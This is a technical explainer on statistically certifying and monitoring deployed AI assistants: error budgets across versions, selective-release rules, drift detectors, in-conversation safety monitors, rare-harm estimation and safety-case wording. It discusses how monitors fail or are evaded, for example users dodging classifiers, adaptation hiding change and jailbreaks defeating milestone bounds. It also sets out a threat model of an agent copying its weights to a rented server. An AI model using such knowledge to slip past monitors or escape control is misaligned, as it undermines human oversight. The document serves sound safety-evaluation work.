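With 100 independent certificates at a 5% error rate each, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%, as Dubey and Huo (2026) calculate in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*. The developer can avoid this by giving the test of version k only part of the permitted 5%:

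α_k = 6 × 0.05 / (π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares total at most 5% however many versions follow. The chance of ever certifying a version that exceeds the limit is therefore at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, so the developer can design each version in response to the previous version's failures.

| Version | Share of the error | Clean interactions needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
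|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | About 3,490 |
| 2 | 0.76% | About 4,880 |
| 10 | 0.030% | About 8,100 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | About 12,700 |

The number of interactions required for each version grows slowly, by about 1,390 each time the version number doubles. A version that the developer tests and then abandons still uses up its share of the allowed error probability. Otherwise, the procedure would repeat the mistake of restarting the count after each failure.

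This works well for versions that stay in service for weeks, but not at the pace Cursor described, with a new checkpoint every five hours. The 26th version would arrive in less than six days and would need more than 10,000 clean, labelled interactions before the next one replaced it.

Testing a version on real traffic also exposes users to it before anyone has certified it. Software companies limit this exposure with canary tests, in which they send an update to a small random group of devices first and withdraw it if performance drops. Lindon, of Netflix, describes the practice in *ERCIM News* (2026) and recommends using anytime-valid tests because engineers watch the results in real time. If a new version of the assistant failed 10 times per 1,000, a gambler who bet on that rate would reach a wealth of 20 after about 280 interactions on average. By then, about three users would have received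 a harmful answer.

For AI agents that run long series of experiments on their own, Lindon suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are wrong. This is a looser standard than limiting the chance of any error to 5%. It may suit a company that wants most of its hundreds of releases to be sound, but it gives little assurance about any particular release, so it is a poor basis for a safety case about one version.

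### Certifying a release rule while the model learns

If the model changes continually, the developer can certify a rule for withholding answers and keep testing it. *Conformal Selective Acting*, by Khosravi and Huo, takes this approach. Their running example is a hospital that fine-tunes its own medical question-answering model every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations.

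The system scores each answer the model proposes, with a lower score when the model is more confident, and withholds the answer if the score is above a threshold. In the benchmark experiments, the score was based on how often five sampled answers agreed. Khosravi and Huo use 15 candidate thresholds and run a separate e-process for each. Each e-process tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets that the answers released at that threshold fail less often than the limit, and who bets nothing on answers that would be withheld.

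A threshold is certified once its gambler's wealth is large enough. The system releases answers under the highest certified threshold, which is the most permissive, and releases nothing until a threshold is certified.

The contract concerns the selective risk, which is the failure rate among released answers. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 answers, and 300 are wrong. The system releases the 500 most confident answers, and 25 of those are wrong. The model's failure rate is 30%, but the selective risk is 5%. The selective risk is usually what matters to users, but a system can keep it low by releasing very few answers, so the developer should also report the share of answers released.

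The guarantee depends on three main conditions:

- **Updates happen only between rounds.** The model and its confidence score must stay fixed until the check on the current answer is complete, which keeps the bets predictable.
- **The thresholds are ordered by risk.** A more permissive threshold must never have a lower failure rate, so that certifying one also vouches for every stricter one. The operator calibrates the score on held-out data to achieve this.
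- **Drift is bounded.** A later update can make a certified threshold unsafe. A second form of the method therefore cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. In period j, each of m thresholds receives 6δ/(π²mj²) of the error budget δ, the same series as before.

The proof also requires a deterministic check, so it doesn't cover human reviewers who disagree or a language model judge. The system should check the answers it withholds as well. Without those results, it gains no evidence for the more permissive thresholds and can't loosen its rule.

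Khosravi and Huo replayed 480 streams from eight medical, financial, legal, scientific and mathematical benchmarks, and the selective risk never exceeded the limit. At the limits they highlight, between 5% and 25%, the method released about half of the answers on average. They then ran 10,300 live rounds on five combinations of model and benchmark while fine-tuning the models. They repeated the data from these rounds in shuffled order to build 100 longer streams, which also had no violations. The shuffling mixes early and late versions of each model, so these streams are probably a weak test of drift.

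In a harder test, the answers arrived in adversarial orders, for example with difficult questions grouped in blocks. The method again had no violations in 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the method as releasing answers in every setting.

The method would need larger stakes for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Its formula sets the stake in proportion to the observed margin below the limit, which can't exceed 0.001, so each bet risks only about 0.1% of the wealth. With δ = 0.05, certifying one threshold would take about 6.4 million clean released answers, compared with about 12,800 if every bet risked half the wealth. The reset schedule would also have to change. Khosravi and Huo suggest resetting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate drift, which is too short for any threshold to qualify, even with the largest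 possible stake.

### Replacing parts of a system without losing the evidence

Dubey and Huo study a service that answers questions from retrieved documents and returns a short list of possible answers. A miss occurs when the list omits the correct answer. The operator may replace the model, the search tool, the documents or the rule for building the list at any time and for any reason. For each new configuration, the operator uses freshly labelled questions to calculate a certificate, or allowance, which is an upper bound on the miss rate. The monitor then raises an alarm if misses exceed the allowance.

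Their protocol has three rules, and their experiments show what happens when an operator breaks each one.

- **Pick, then calibrate.** The operator chooses the configuration first and only then collects the labelled questions that certify it. When the operator replaced a model with a smaller one and kept the calibration from the old model, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Fresh calibration kept it at 9.9%.
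- **Budget every attempt.** Each certificate spends part of one error budget, even if the operator discards it. In simulations with 100 refreshes at 5% each, 99.2% of runs had a wrong certificate or a false alarm. With a shared budget, the figure was 4.9%, within the permitted 10%.
- **Act before the outcome.** The configuration, the allowance and the monitor's stake must be fixed before the next question arrives. A monitor that set the allowance after seeing the outcome raised false alarms in 15% of runs, three times its budget.

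After each question, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ_t(M_t − b_t), where M_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, b_t is the allowance and λ_t is the stake. This reverses the earlier bet, so wealth now grows after a miss. The monitor is not reset at any refresh. If it raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ_e, and the certificates share an error budget of δ_cal, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most δ_e + δ_cal.

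To prove this, Dubey and Huo consider a second gambler who makes the same bets but loses everything as soon as the system uses a wrong certificate. This gambler's wealth is a supermartingale whatever the operator does, so Ville's inequality gives the first term. The two gamblers' wealth differs only if some certificate is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ_cal.

Raising an alarm requires only evidence that some version exceeded its allowance, so evidence from old versions remains useful. In simulations with a refresh every 100 questions and a miss rate 4 percentage points above the allowance, the continuous monitor detected the excess in 99.9% of runs. Two valid monitors that restarted at each refresh and divided their error budget detected it in 0.6% and 4.5% of runs. A developer certifying safety can't carry wealth from one version to the next in the same way, because the version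 that met the limit may be an old one.

With stored scores from a small language model, the alarm sounded on all 210 streams that an independent audit had rated harmful and on none of the 222 that were harmless or unchanged. The changes were in the subject of multiple-choice test questions, and the target miss rate was 10%, so these results provide little evidence about rare failures.

For the assistant, the allowance can be the risk limit. The monitor then needs no certificates, and the whole 5% can go to the alarm. But the absence of an alarm doesn't certify a version, because the monitor may have too little data. The developer still needs the bet on safety to certify one.

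### Detecting a change after a long quiet period

A gambler who bets on failures loses money while the assistant behaves well. Suppose the gambler bets on a rate of 3 failures per 1,000 interactions, but the assistant fails only 0.3 times per 1,000 for 10,000 interactions. The gambler's wealth typically falls to about 5 parts in 100 million. If the failure rate then rises to 3 per 1,000, the gambler needs about 15,500 more interactions to reach a wealth of 20, while one who started when the rate changed would need about 2,600.

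Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler before every interaction and adding up their wealth. If all gamblers make the same bet and L_n is the multiplier for interaction n, the total follows

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0.

The alarm sounds when the gamblers' total wealth reaches a threshold A. Before any change, each gambler's expected wealth is at most 1. One gambler starts at each interaction, so the expected total when the alarm sounds is at most the expected number of interactions so far. Since the total is at least A at that moment, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A interactions.

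With A = 1,000,000, the assistant's monitor would average at least a million interactions before a false alarm. If the failure rate rose to 3 per 1,000, the average delay in detecting it would be at most about 11,000 interactions, however long the quiet period had lasted. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm, because a busy assistant could handle a million interactions in a day and so might average one false alarm a day. Shin and colleagues also give a version with the stricter guarantee, in which later gamblers start with less money so that all the starting amounts total at most 1. The delay then tends to grow with the logarithm of the time before the change.

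A monitor can react sooner if it uses the size of each error instead of only counting failures. One such monitor is the conformal test martingale, which ranks each new error among earlier ones. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely and a gambler who bets on the ranks can't expect a profit. However, such a monitor also raises alarms about harmless changes.

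In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) adapt an alarm for changes in the data so that it ignores some of them. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. If the patients become slightly younger, the method gives more weight to earlier errors on young patients, and no alarm is needed. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, reweighting fails and the alarm sounds. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds and the second does not, the likely cause is a change in the illness itself, such as a new strain that is severe in children.

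On three datasets with harmful changes, this method raised the alarm after 115 to 190 observations on average, compared with 475 to 813 for a monitor that tracked the failure rate directly. Both had an anytime-valid guarantee. When both types guaranteed only an average wait between false alarms, this method lost most of its advantage, and the two were about equally fast on a bicycle-rental dataset.

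The first four versions of the paper contained an error in the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected it by adding the condition that the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Their experiments are unaffected. The condition matters for deployed assistants because an operator who patches the system after three failures in a row is reacting to the order.

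### Alarms within a single conversation

Some monitors check an answer or conversation as it unfolds and stop it if it seems unsafe. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequential test for this. A separate model scores each step, and the test estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one. If this likelihood ratio were exact, it would be a valid e-process. Because it is estimated, the paper also provides a threshold calibrated on successful runs. Limiting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 such runs.

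*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of this test with a simpler rule that stops the output once a single score falls below a calibrated threshold. The simple rule was competitive at detecting wrong mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, and it usually raised alarms earlier. One version of the sequential test exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on one model at the strictest settings, perhaps because it relied on estimated ratios. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, but with a general-purpose classifier they caught less than 80% in another.

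All these calibrated thresholds require the calibration data to be exchangeable with the deployment data. An update to the model can break that assumption, and so can users who learn to avoid the classifier.

### When the monitor's own loop breaks its assumption

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested whether exchangeability holds in a realistic system. They added an adapter, a filter that corrects forecasts as the true values arrive, to three frozen forecasting models. They used a conformal test martingale to monitor the adapter's errors. When the martingale's wealth reached 20, the system flagged a drift and made the adapter learn faster.

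They ran three forms of this system on five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic, for a total of 135 runs. If the errors had been exchangeable, at most about 7 runs should have raised any alarm. All 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each. Control runs pointed to the cause:

| Input to the monitor | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| Real streams | 135 of 135 |
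| Exchangeable artificial scores, same monitor code | At most 1 of 60 |
| Full adaptive system on artificial data without drift | 60 of 60 |

The second row shows that the code was not at fault. The first row alone doesn't prove that the alarms were false, because real weather and traffic change. The third row is stronger evidence, because the underlying process had not changed and the alarms came from the system's own adaptation. Han and Qu also fed the ranks from the real runs to e-detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold from 1,000 to 100,000.

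Repeated alarms did harm during a brief disturbance in the weather data by keeping the adapter in its fast-learning mode. With one forecasting model, the adapter's peak error was 12 times that of an adapter without the monitor. With the other two models, the system diverged in all six runs. The most useful part of the design was a simple check that limited the effect of isolated extreme values, but it had no statistical guarantee.

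In an October 2026 follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues traced the alarms on drift-free data to the adapter's estimate of how noisy its errors were. Its scores rose gradually while the adapter was still learning this estimate. When they fixed the estimate, only 1 to 3 of 60 runs raised an alarm. The same change had no effect on the alarms in the real streams, so those must have had another cause.

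One study proved that overlapping labels are enough to break exchangeability. Each forecast covered the next m = 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values. Even with a perfect forecaster and independent noise, the score is a moving sum of m squared errors, and two scores k steps apart have a correlation of (m − k)/m. Neighbouring scores therefore have a correlation of 95/96, and scores 96 steps apart have none. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair would have the same correlation, because reordering the data would not change its joint distribution. In simulations with a perfect forecaster, overlapping labels alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59.

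Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee for the perfect forecaster, but Han and colleagues have not proved this for a system that is still learning. They also found that adaptation can hide a real change. After a lasting shift, the adapter corrected its forecasts so quickly that an e-detector monitoring its errors raised no alarm within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. When the e-detector monitored the errors of the original frozen model instead, it raised an alarm in 28 of the 45. A developer who keeps updating a model should therefore consider running a frozen copy on a sample of requests for comparison.

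### Why tests of conditional risk avoid this problem

An exchangeability test checks whether the order of the data carries any information. In a deployment with feedback, it nearly always does. An alarm from the test may correctly indicate that the data are not exchangeable, but it doesn't show that the system has become unsafe.

A test of conditional risk checks only whether p_t exceeds the limit. Suppose patches and users' tricks move the assistant's risk back and forth between 0.2 and 0.8 per 1,000. The data are not exchangeable, but every bet on excess failures is unfavourable to the gambler because the risk stays below the limit of 1 per 1,000. An e-detector's guarantee holds under the same condition. Shin and colleagues show that each multiplier must have an expected value of at most 1 given the history, but the data need not be independent or identically distributed. The e-detectors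 in Han and Qu's study failed because they used conformal ranks, which meet this condition only if the scores are exchangeable. An e-detector that bets on labelled failures doesn't need exchangeability.

Dubey and Huo compared the two approaches by changing the scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged. Their risk monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs under each change, while the exchangeability monitor did so in 14% to 97%.

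The risk monitor still depends on correct labels and on stakes fixed in advance. It also depends on exchangeability if its allowance comes from a certificate computed on a calibration sample, because that certificate is valid only while new questions resemble the sample. The assistant avoids this by using the risk limit itself as the allowance.

Overlapping labels can also make a risk monitor count the same mistake more than once. If reviewers label the last ten turns after every turn, one harmful answer produces ten failures in a row. The conditional risk is close to 1 after the first failure, so an alarm is correct under that definition, even though only one answer was harmful. The developer should label separate blocks of turns instead.

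A developer can use both kinds of monitor. The exchangeability monitor is often faster, so its alarms can prompt extra audits or recalibration. Only the risk monitor should support a statement about the failure rate or trigger an automatic change to the system.

### Checking the deployed monitor

Han and Qu recommend that every report with an anytime-valid claim include a null-calibration check, which measures how often the deployed monitor raises a false alarm. For the assistant, the check could work as follows.

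1. Freeze the monitor exactly as it runs in production, including its resets, calibration window, audit weights and automatic responses.
2. Feed it artificial outcomes with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, for as many interactions as the planned deployment. For a monitor that assumes exchangeability, use recorded scores in random order.
3. Repeat the test with the full system in the loop, including any component that learns or reacts to alarms, on simulated traffic that does not drift. In Han and Qu's study, only this step revealed the problem.
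4. Count the runs with at least one alarm. If the permitted rate is 5%, about 3 of 60 runs should raise an alarm at most, and 7 or more would be good evidence that the monitor exceeds its rate. Showing with 95% confidence that it stays below 5% takes 59 runs without an alarm, or 93 with one.
5. Raise the simulated failure rate to 3 per 1,000 partway through and record how long the alarm takes. A monitor that never raises a false alarm may also be too slow to catch a real change.

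The developer should repeat the check whenever the monitor or its automatic response changes, and publish the raw number of alarms from the real deployment beside the results.

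## Harms too rare to measure directly

A popular assistant has enough traffic to test a limit of 1 in 1,000 within minutes. But some harms, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, are so serious that the limit has to be far lower. If no harm has been observed, the bound on its rate is 3.0 divided by the number of interactions, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many interactions.

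| Risk limit | Labelled interactions needed, no failures | Needed with one failure, planned count | Time for a clean record at 1 million labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 474 million | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8 years |

Ao and colleagues used an illustrative price of $0.20 per human review. At that price, labelling 300 million interactions would cost $60 million, and the developer would probably replace the model before the reviewers finished. Buhl and colleagues sketched an objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Showing that it had been met would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

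Better statistical methods can't reduce the minimum number of harm-free observations that a valid test needs to certify a system at 95% confidence. A developer who wants to claim more has to rely on an assumption in place of the missing data.

### Two classic calculations

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that some safety-critical software must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could demonstrate it. For example, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) of testing without a failure.

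In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

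Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it almost certainly passed the required 275 million in July. Proving the claim also requires that nobody died in those miles. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

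The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. For the period through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). A claim about deaths based on these figures must assume that deaths fall in proportion to other crashes. It would also apply only to similar roads, since the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban ones (Quartz, 2026).

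### Adding prior evidence

A developer usually has other reasons to believe that a system is safe, such as verified safeguards or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the count of failures, but it requires a prior distribution over all possible failure rates. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

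*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to assess failures too rare to measure directly. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in a billion." The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

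For a clean record, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts the assessor's 90% on exactly 1 in a billion, the highest rate that meets the stated goal. The other 10% goes just above the risk limit, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. With θ as the assessor's confidence, ε as the goal and p0 as the limit, the probability that the system meets the limit after n clean interactions is at least

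θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n].

Suppose the limit is 1 in 100 million. After 83 million clean interactions, the first term is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 and the second is 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044, so the probability is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.044), or 95%. The prior evidence reduces the number of clean interactions needed from about 300 million to 83 million. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence instead of 90% needs 173 million, and one who starts with 50% needs 327 million, which is more than without any prior evidence. An assessor who starts with 95% needs no data, because that is already the required confidence.

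Like Pilditch's Bayesian intervals, this 95% doesn't limit the rate of false certification. The calculation also assumes independent outcomes and a constant failure rate, assumptions that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not hold.

A single failure greatly increases the total the method requires. Under the least favourable prior, a good system then has the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because such a system would hardly ever produce the observed failure. If that rate is 1 in a trillion, the required total rises from 83 million to about 1 billion.

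Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on how many similar systems, built and verified in a similar way, proved as good as expected. Supporting an initial confidence of 90% this way, at the 95% confidence level, would take 29 such systems, all of which proved as good as expected. But confirming that just one of them fails at most once in a billion interactions takes 3 billion interactions without a failure. This approach is more realistic for a simple safeguard that engineers can verify directly, such as a program that blocks a fixed list of commands, than for a language model.

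Evidence from earlier conditions can also help support a safety claim. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao studied a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raised the reported confidence that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios from 84.4% to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it as much, and further winter data added almost nothing.

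Even this gain may be overstated. The paper presents its result as the lowest confidence possible under any prior that meets the conditions, but omits the proof. The following prior meets all the conditions.

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
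| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

After the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of about 84.7%, well below 89.9%, mainly because of the second row. Clean winter driving can't rule out that summer is worse, so the assumption that it is no worse needs separate support. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to the share of difficult scenarios, which fell from 14% to 9%. A developer could similarly compare how often users make risky requests before and after a change, but this would miss a new kind of failure on ordinary requests.

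The amount of detail in the log can also change the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log records one failure without its type, enough failure-free operation afterwards can restore the assessor's 95% confidence. If the log records the type, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the combined failure rate, confidence falls to zero and never recovers. This happens because the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor almost never fails in this way, in which case the observed failure would be strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

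With the less detailed log, the assessor can therefore make a claim that the full record doesn't support, even though the method was conservative both times. Setting a separate lowest rate for each type makes recovery possible again. When there were no failures, the extra detail made no difference. The assistant's developer should record the kind of harm in each failure, use it to recalculate the result, and check how much the result depends on the assumed lowest rates.

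### Measuring the steps towards a catastrophe

Some catastrophes require an agent to succeed at several steps in a row. For example, to set up a working copy of itself outside its developer's control, an agent might have to obtain money, rent a server, copy its weights and start the copy. Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced a way of testing such tasks, in which evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be proved from a record with no successes.

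Suppose an agent fails all 75 attempts at each of four milestones, 300 attempts in total. If the chance of completing the whole task is at most the product of the four success rates, it is below 1 in 100 million with 95% confidence. One success rate could still be as high as 4%, but then the other three would have to be practically zero. Establishing the same bound by testing the whole task directly would take 300 million runs, all of them failures.

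An agent in deployment may get many attempts, so the total risk also depends on what it loses when it fails. With B attempts, k milestones and success rates p_1 to p_k, the chance of ever completing the task is at most

- (B − k + 1) × p_1 × … × p_k if a failure sends the agent back to the start, because there are B − k + 1 places where an unbroken run of successes could begin.
- [B! / (k!(B − k)!)] × p_1 × … × p_k if the agent keeps its progress, because the k successes can then fall on any k of the B attempts.

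For a total risk of at most 1 in 100 million, these formulas give the following numbers of failed milestone tests.

| What the agent loses after a failure | Tests needed for 4 attempts in deployment | Tests needed for 1,000 attempts in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 300 | About 1,700 |
| Only the failed attempt | 300 | About 135,000 |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a published record of ten failures at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, they can bound the total risk at 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Checkpoints that save some progress give results in between. A developer could therefore lower the risk by wiping the agent's memory and working files after each failure, provided that no progress survives elsewhere.

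The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of reaching each milestone in deployment is no higher than the success rate from the tests, whatever happened earlier and however the agent adapts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests don't check it. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip milestones or reach the goal by another route.

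A shared cause of success can remove the whole advantage of testing milestones separately. Suppose a jailbreak disables the agent's refusals in 1% of runs, and the agent succeeds at every milestone in those runs and fails at every milestone in the rest. Separate tests from fresh starts would show a 1% success rate at each of the four milestones, and multiplying the rates would give 1 in 100 million. The true chance of completing the task is 1%, a million times higher. Without assumptions about how the milestones depend on one another, 300 failed milestone tests show only that the chance of completing the task is below about 1%, the same as 300 failed runs of the whole task.

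A developer can check for such dependence by starting some tests from states the agent reached on its own. They can also test whether success at one milestone makes success at the next more likely. On an easier version of the task, complete successes may be common enough to compare their rate with the product of the milestone rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone methods underestimated the rate of complete success. Agreement on the easier version is useful evidence, but it can't rule out a rare shared cause that appears only in the dangerous version.

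### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A developer with access to a model's output probabilities can alter the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the change. This method, importance sampling, uses the same kind of weighting as the audits described earlier. If p(y) is the original model's probability of writing output y, q(y) is the altered model's probability, and F(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from N outputs of the altered model is

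(1/N) × sum of F(y_i) p(y_i)/q(y_i).

For instance, suppose the original model fails once in 100 million outputs and the altered model fails in 10% of them. If every failure became more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 1 in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered model then contains about 100 failures and gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that sampling directly from the original model would almost certainly find no failures and give an estimate of zero. The paper's method combines samples from several altered distributions.

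In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model automatically, rewarding outputs that resembled the failure and penalising the model for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly by estimating the chance that a chosen word or word fragment would appear, because they could calculate the true probability independently.

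For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in outputs of 50 tokens (words or word fragments), the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. The method used roughly 950 times less computation, including the computation for training the altered model. The reduction was much smaller for more complicated events. When three chosen words had to appear in any order, the largest reduction was a factor of 11, and for the more common events the method used more computation than direct sampling.

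The altered model has to make every important route to failure common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original model fails by route A with probability 1 in 10 billion and by route B with probability 99 in 10 billion. Training the altered model makes route A common but raises route B only to 1 in a million. In 99.9% of samples of 1,000 outputs, route B never appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 10 billion, which is 100 times too low. In the other 0.1%, a single failure by route B has such a large weight that the estimate is about 1,000 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a developer who runs the method once will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

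Ordinary diagnostics can miss this problem because they use only the weights of sampled outputs. If all the sampled failures follow route A, their weights may be nearly equal and the estimate will look precise. Mixing in outputs from the original model guarantees some coverage, but even if half the samples come from that model, ruling out a missed route whose probability is 1 in 100 million takes up to 600 million samples.

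### Approaching a failure in stages

Staged-threshold methods divide a rare failure into more common steps. A score measures how close each output is to failure. At each stage, the method finds the cutoff score for the top tenth of samples and generates new samples above it. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares measured at each stage, so eight stages of 10% each give 0.1^8, or 1 in 100 million. With 20,000 samples per stage, this takes 160,000 samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 10 billion for a typical relative error of 10%.

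*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes the score from a neural network's internal representations. It estimates how often jailbreaks would succeed among a population of mostly ordinary users, and reports an average error of 2.6%. However, the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't show that the estimates are that accurate.

They also use Ville's inequality to show that, under their assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the true value. This gives a lower limit on the risk, but a safety claim needs an upper limit, because an estimate of zero would satisfy the guarantee however dangerous the system was.

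Staged methods can also miss a route to the harm. If the score measures similarity to known jailbreaks, an unfamiliar one may score so low that the method discards it at the first stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) runs the stages on a model's internal activations, which avoids many of the zero estimates that searches over prompts produce. The samples come from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate is reliable only if that distribution also describes extreme ones. On small models, the method was often more accurate than the best alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they probably would in a safety case, an alternative that tended to overestimate did better.

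All these estimates apply to a stated prompt or population of prompts. Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their result doesn't cover users who reword a request after a refusal. To cover those users, a developer would have to combine results from many prompts and account for how users choose their prompts.

This method relies on the search having found every route that contributes much to the risk. A developer can test this by planting several routes with known probabilities and checking whether the method recovers their total. The developer can also repeat the search with different scores and starting points and, for failures common enough to sample directly, compare the estimate with the measured rate. If the altered model used for importance sampling gives a lower probability than the original model does to any failure that red teams or users found independently, the search has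 neglected that route and the estimate may be far too low.

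## What a safety case may claim from the result

A safety case that cites an upper bound must state the conditions the bound depends on. In the audit described earlier, reviewers read half of the flagged interactions and 1% of the others in a log of one million. The upper bound was 0.96 failures per 1,000, just within the assistant's limit of 1 per 1,000. But the calculation assumed the reviewers' labels were correct, so it supports a claim only about answers that these reviewers would label harmful.

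To make a claim about harmful answers themselves, the developer has to allow for the ones reviewers miss. Suppose the developer allocates the permitted 5% error in advance, with 1 percentage point for the reviewers' sensitivity, 0.5 for the flagged interactions and 3.5 for the rest. Reviewers caught all 50 planted failures, which shows, at the 1% error level, that they catch at least 91% of failures of that kind. The bound is then 1.10 per 1,000, so the developer can no longer show from the same log and labels that the assistant meets its limit.

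If the developer had planned a 2% audit of the unflagged interactions instead, and reviewers had found four failures there, the bound would be 0.81 per 1,000. The safety case could then make this claim:

> With 95% confidence, the assistant gave harmful answers in at most 0.81 of every 1,000 interactions on average from 1 to 31 October 2026. This covers all 1,000,000 consumer chats with version B under one system prompt. The labelling guide of 15 September defines "harmful". Reviewers audited flagged chats with probability 50% and the others with probability 2%. The bound assumes that reviewers recognise at least 91% of harmful answers, a figure that comes from a test with 50 planted failures.

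The dates, version and traffic specify which failure rate the claim covers, and the audit probabilities let a reviewer recompute the bound. The statement about sensitivity must describe the whole labelling process. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) amended its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A component can have much higher sensitivity than the full system. If only 80% of failures reach a classifier and it catches 95% of those, the full system catches 76% of failures.

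### What the 95% covers

The 95% describes how often the procedure avoids a false certification, so a safety case should not claim that "there is a 95% chance that the assistant is safe". That chance also depends on which systems developers submit. Suppose 100 developers each test an assistant, and 90 of the assistants are just above the limit. With a 5% error rate, up to 4.5 of these pass on average. If 4.5 pass, and the ten assistants within the limit all pass too, about 31% of the certified assistants exceed the limit.

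A safety case with several bounds should state whether the 95% confidence applies to each bound or to all of them together. For twelve monthly readings from a single confidence sequence, the 95% covers all twelve together, but each reading describes the average since the start of the count. A developer who wants a separate claim for each month has to divide the 5% error probability among the months, as with successive versions.

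### Four steps that need other evidence

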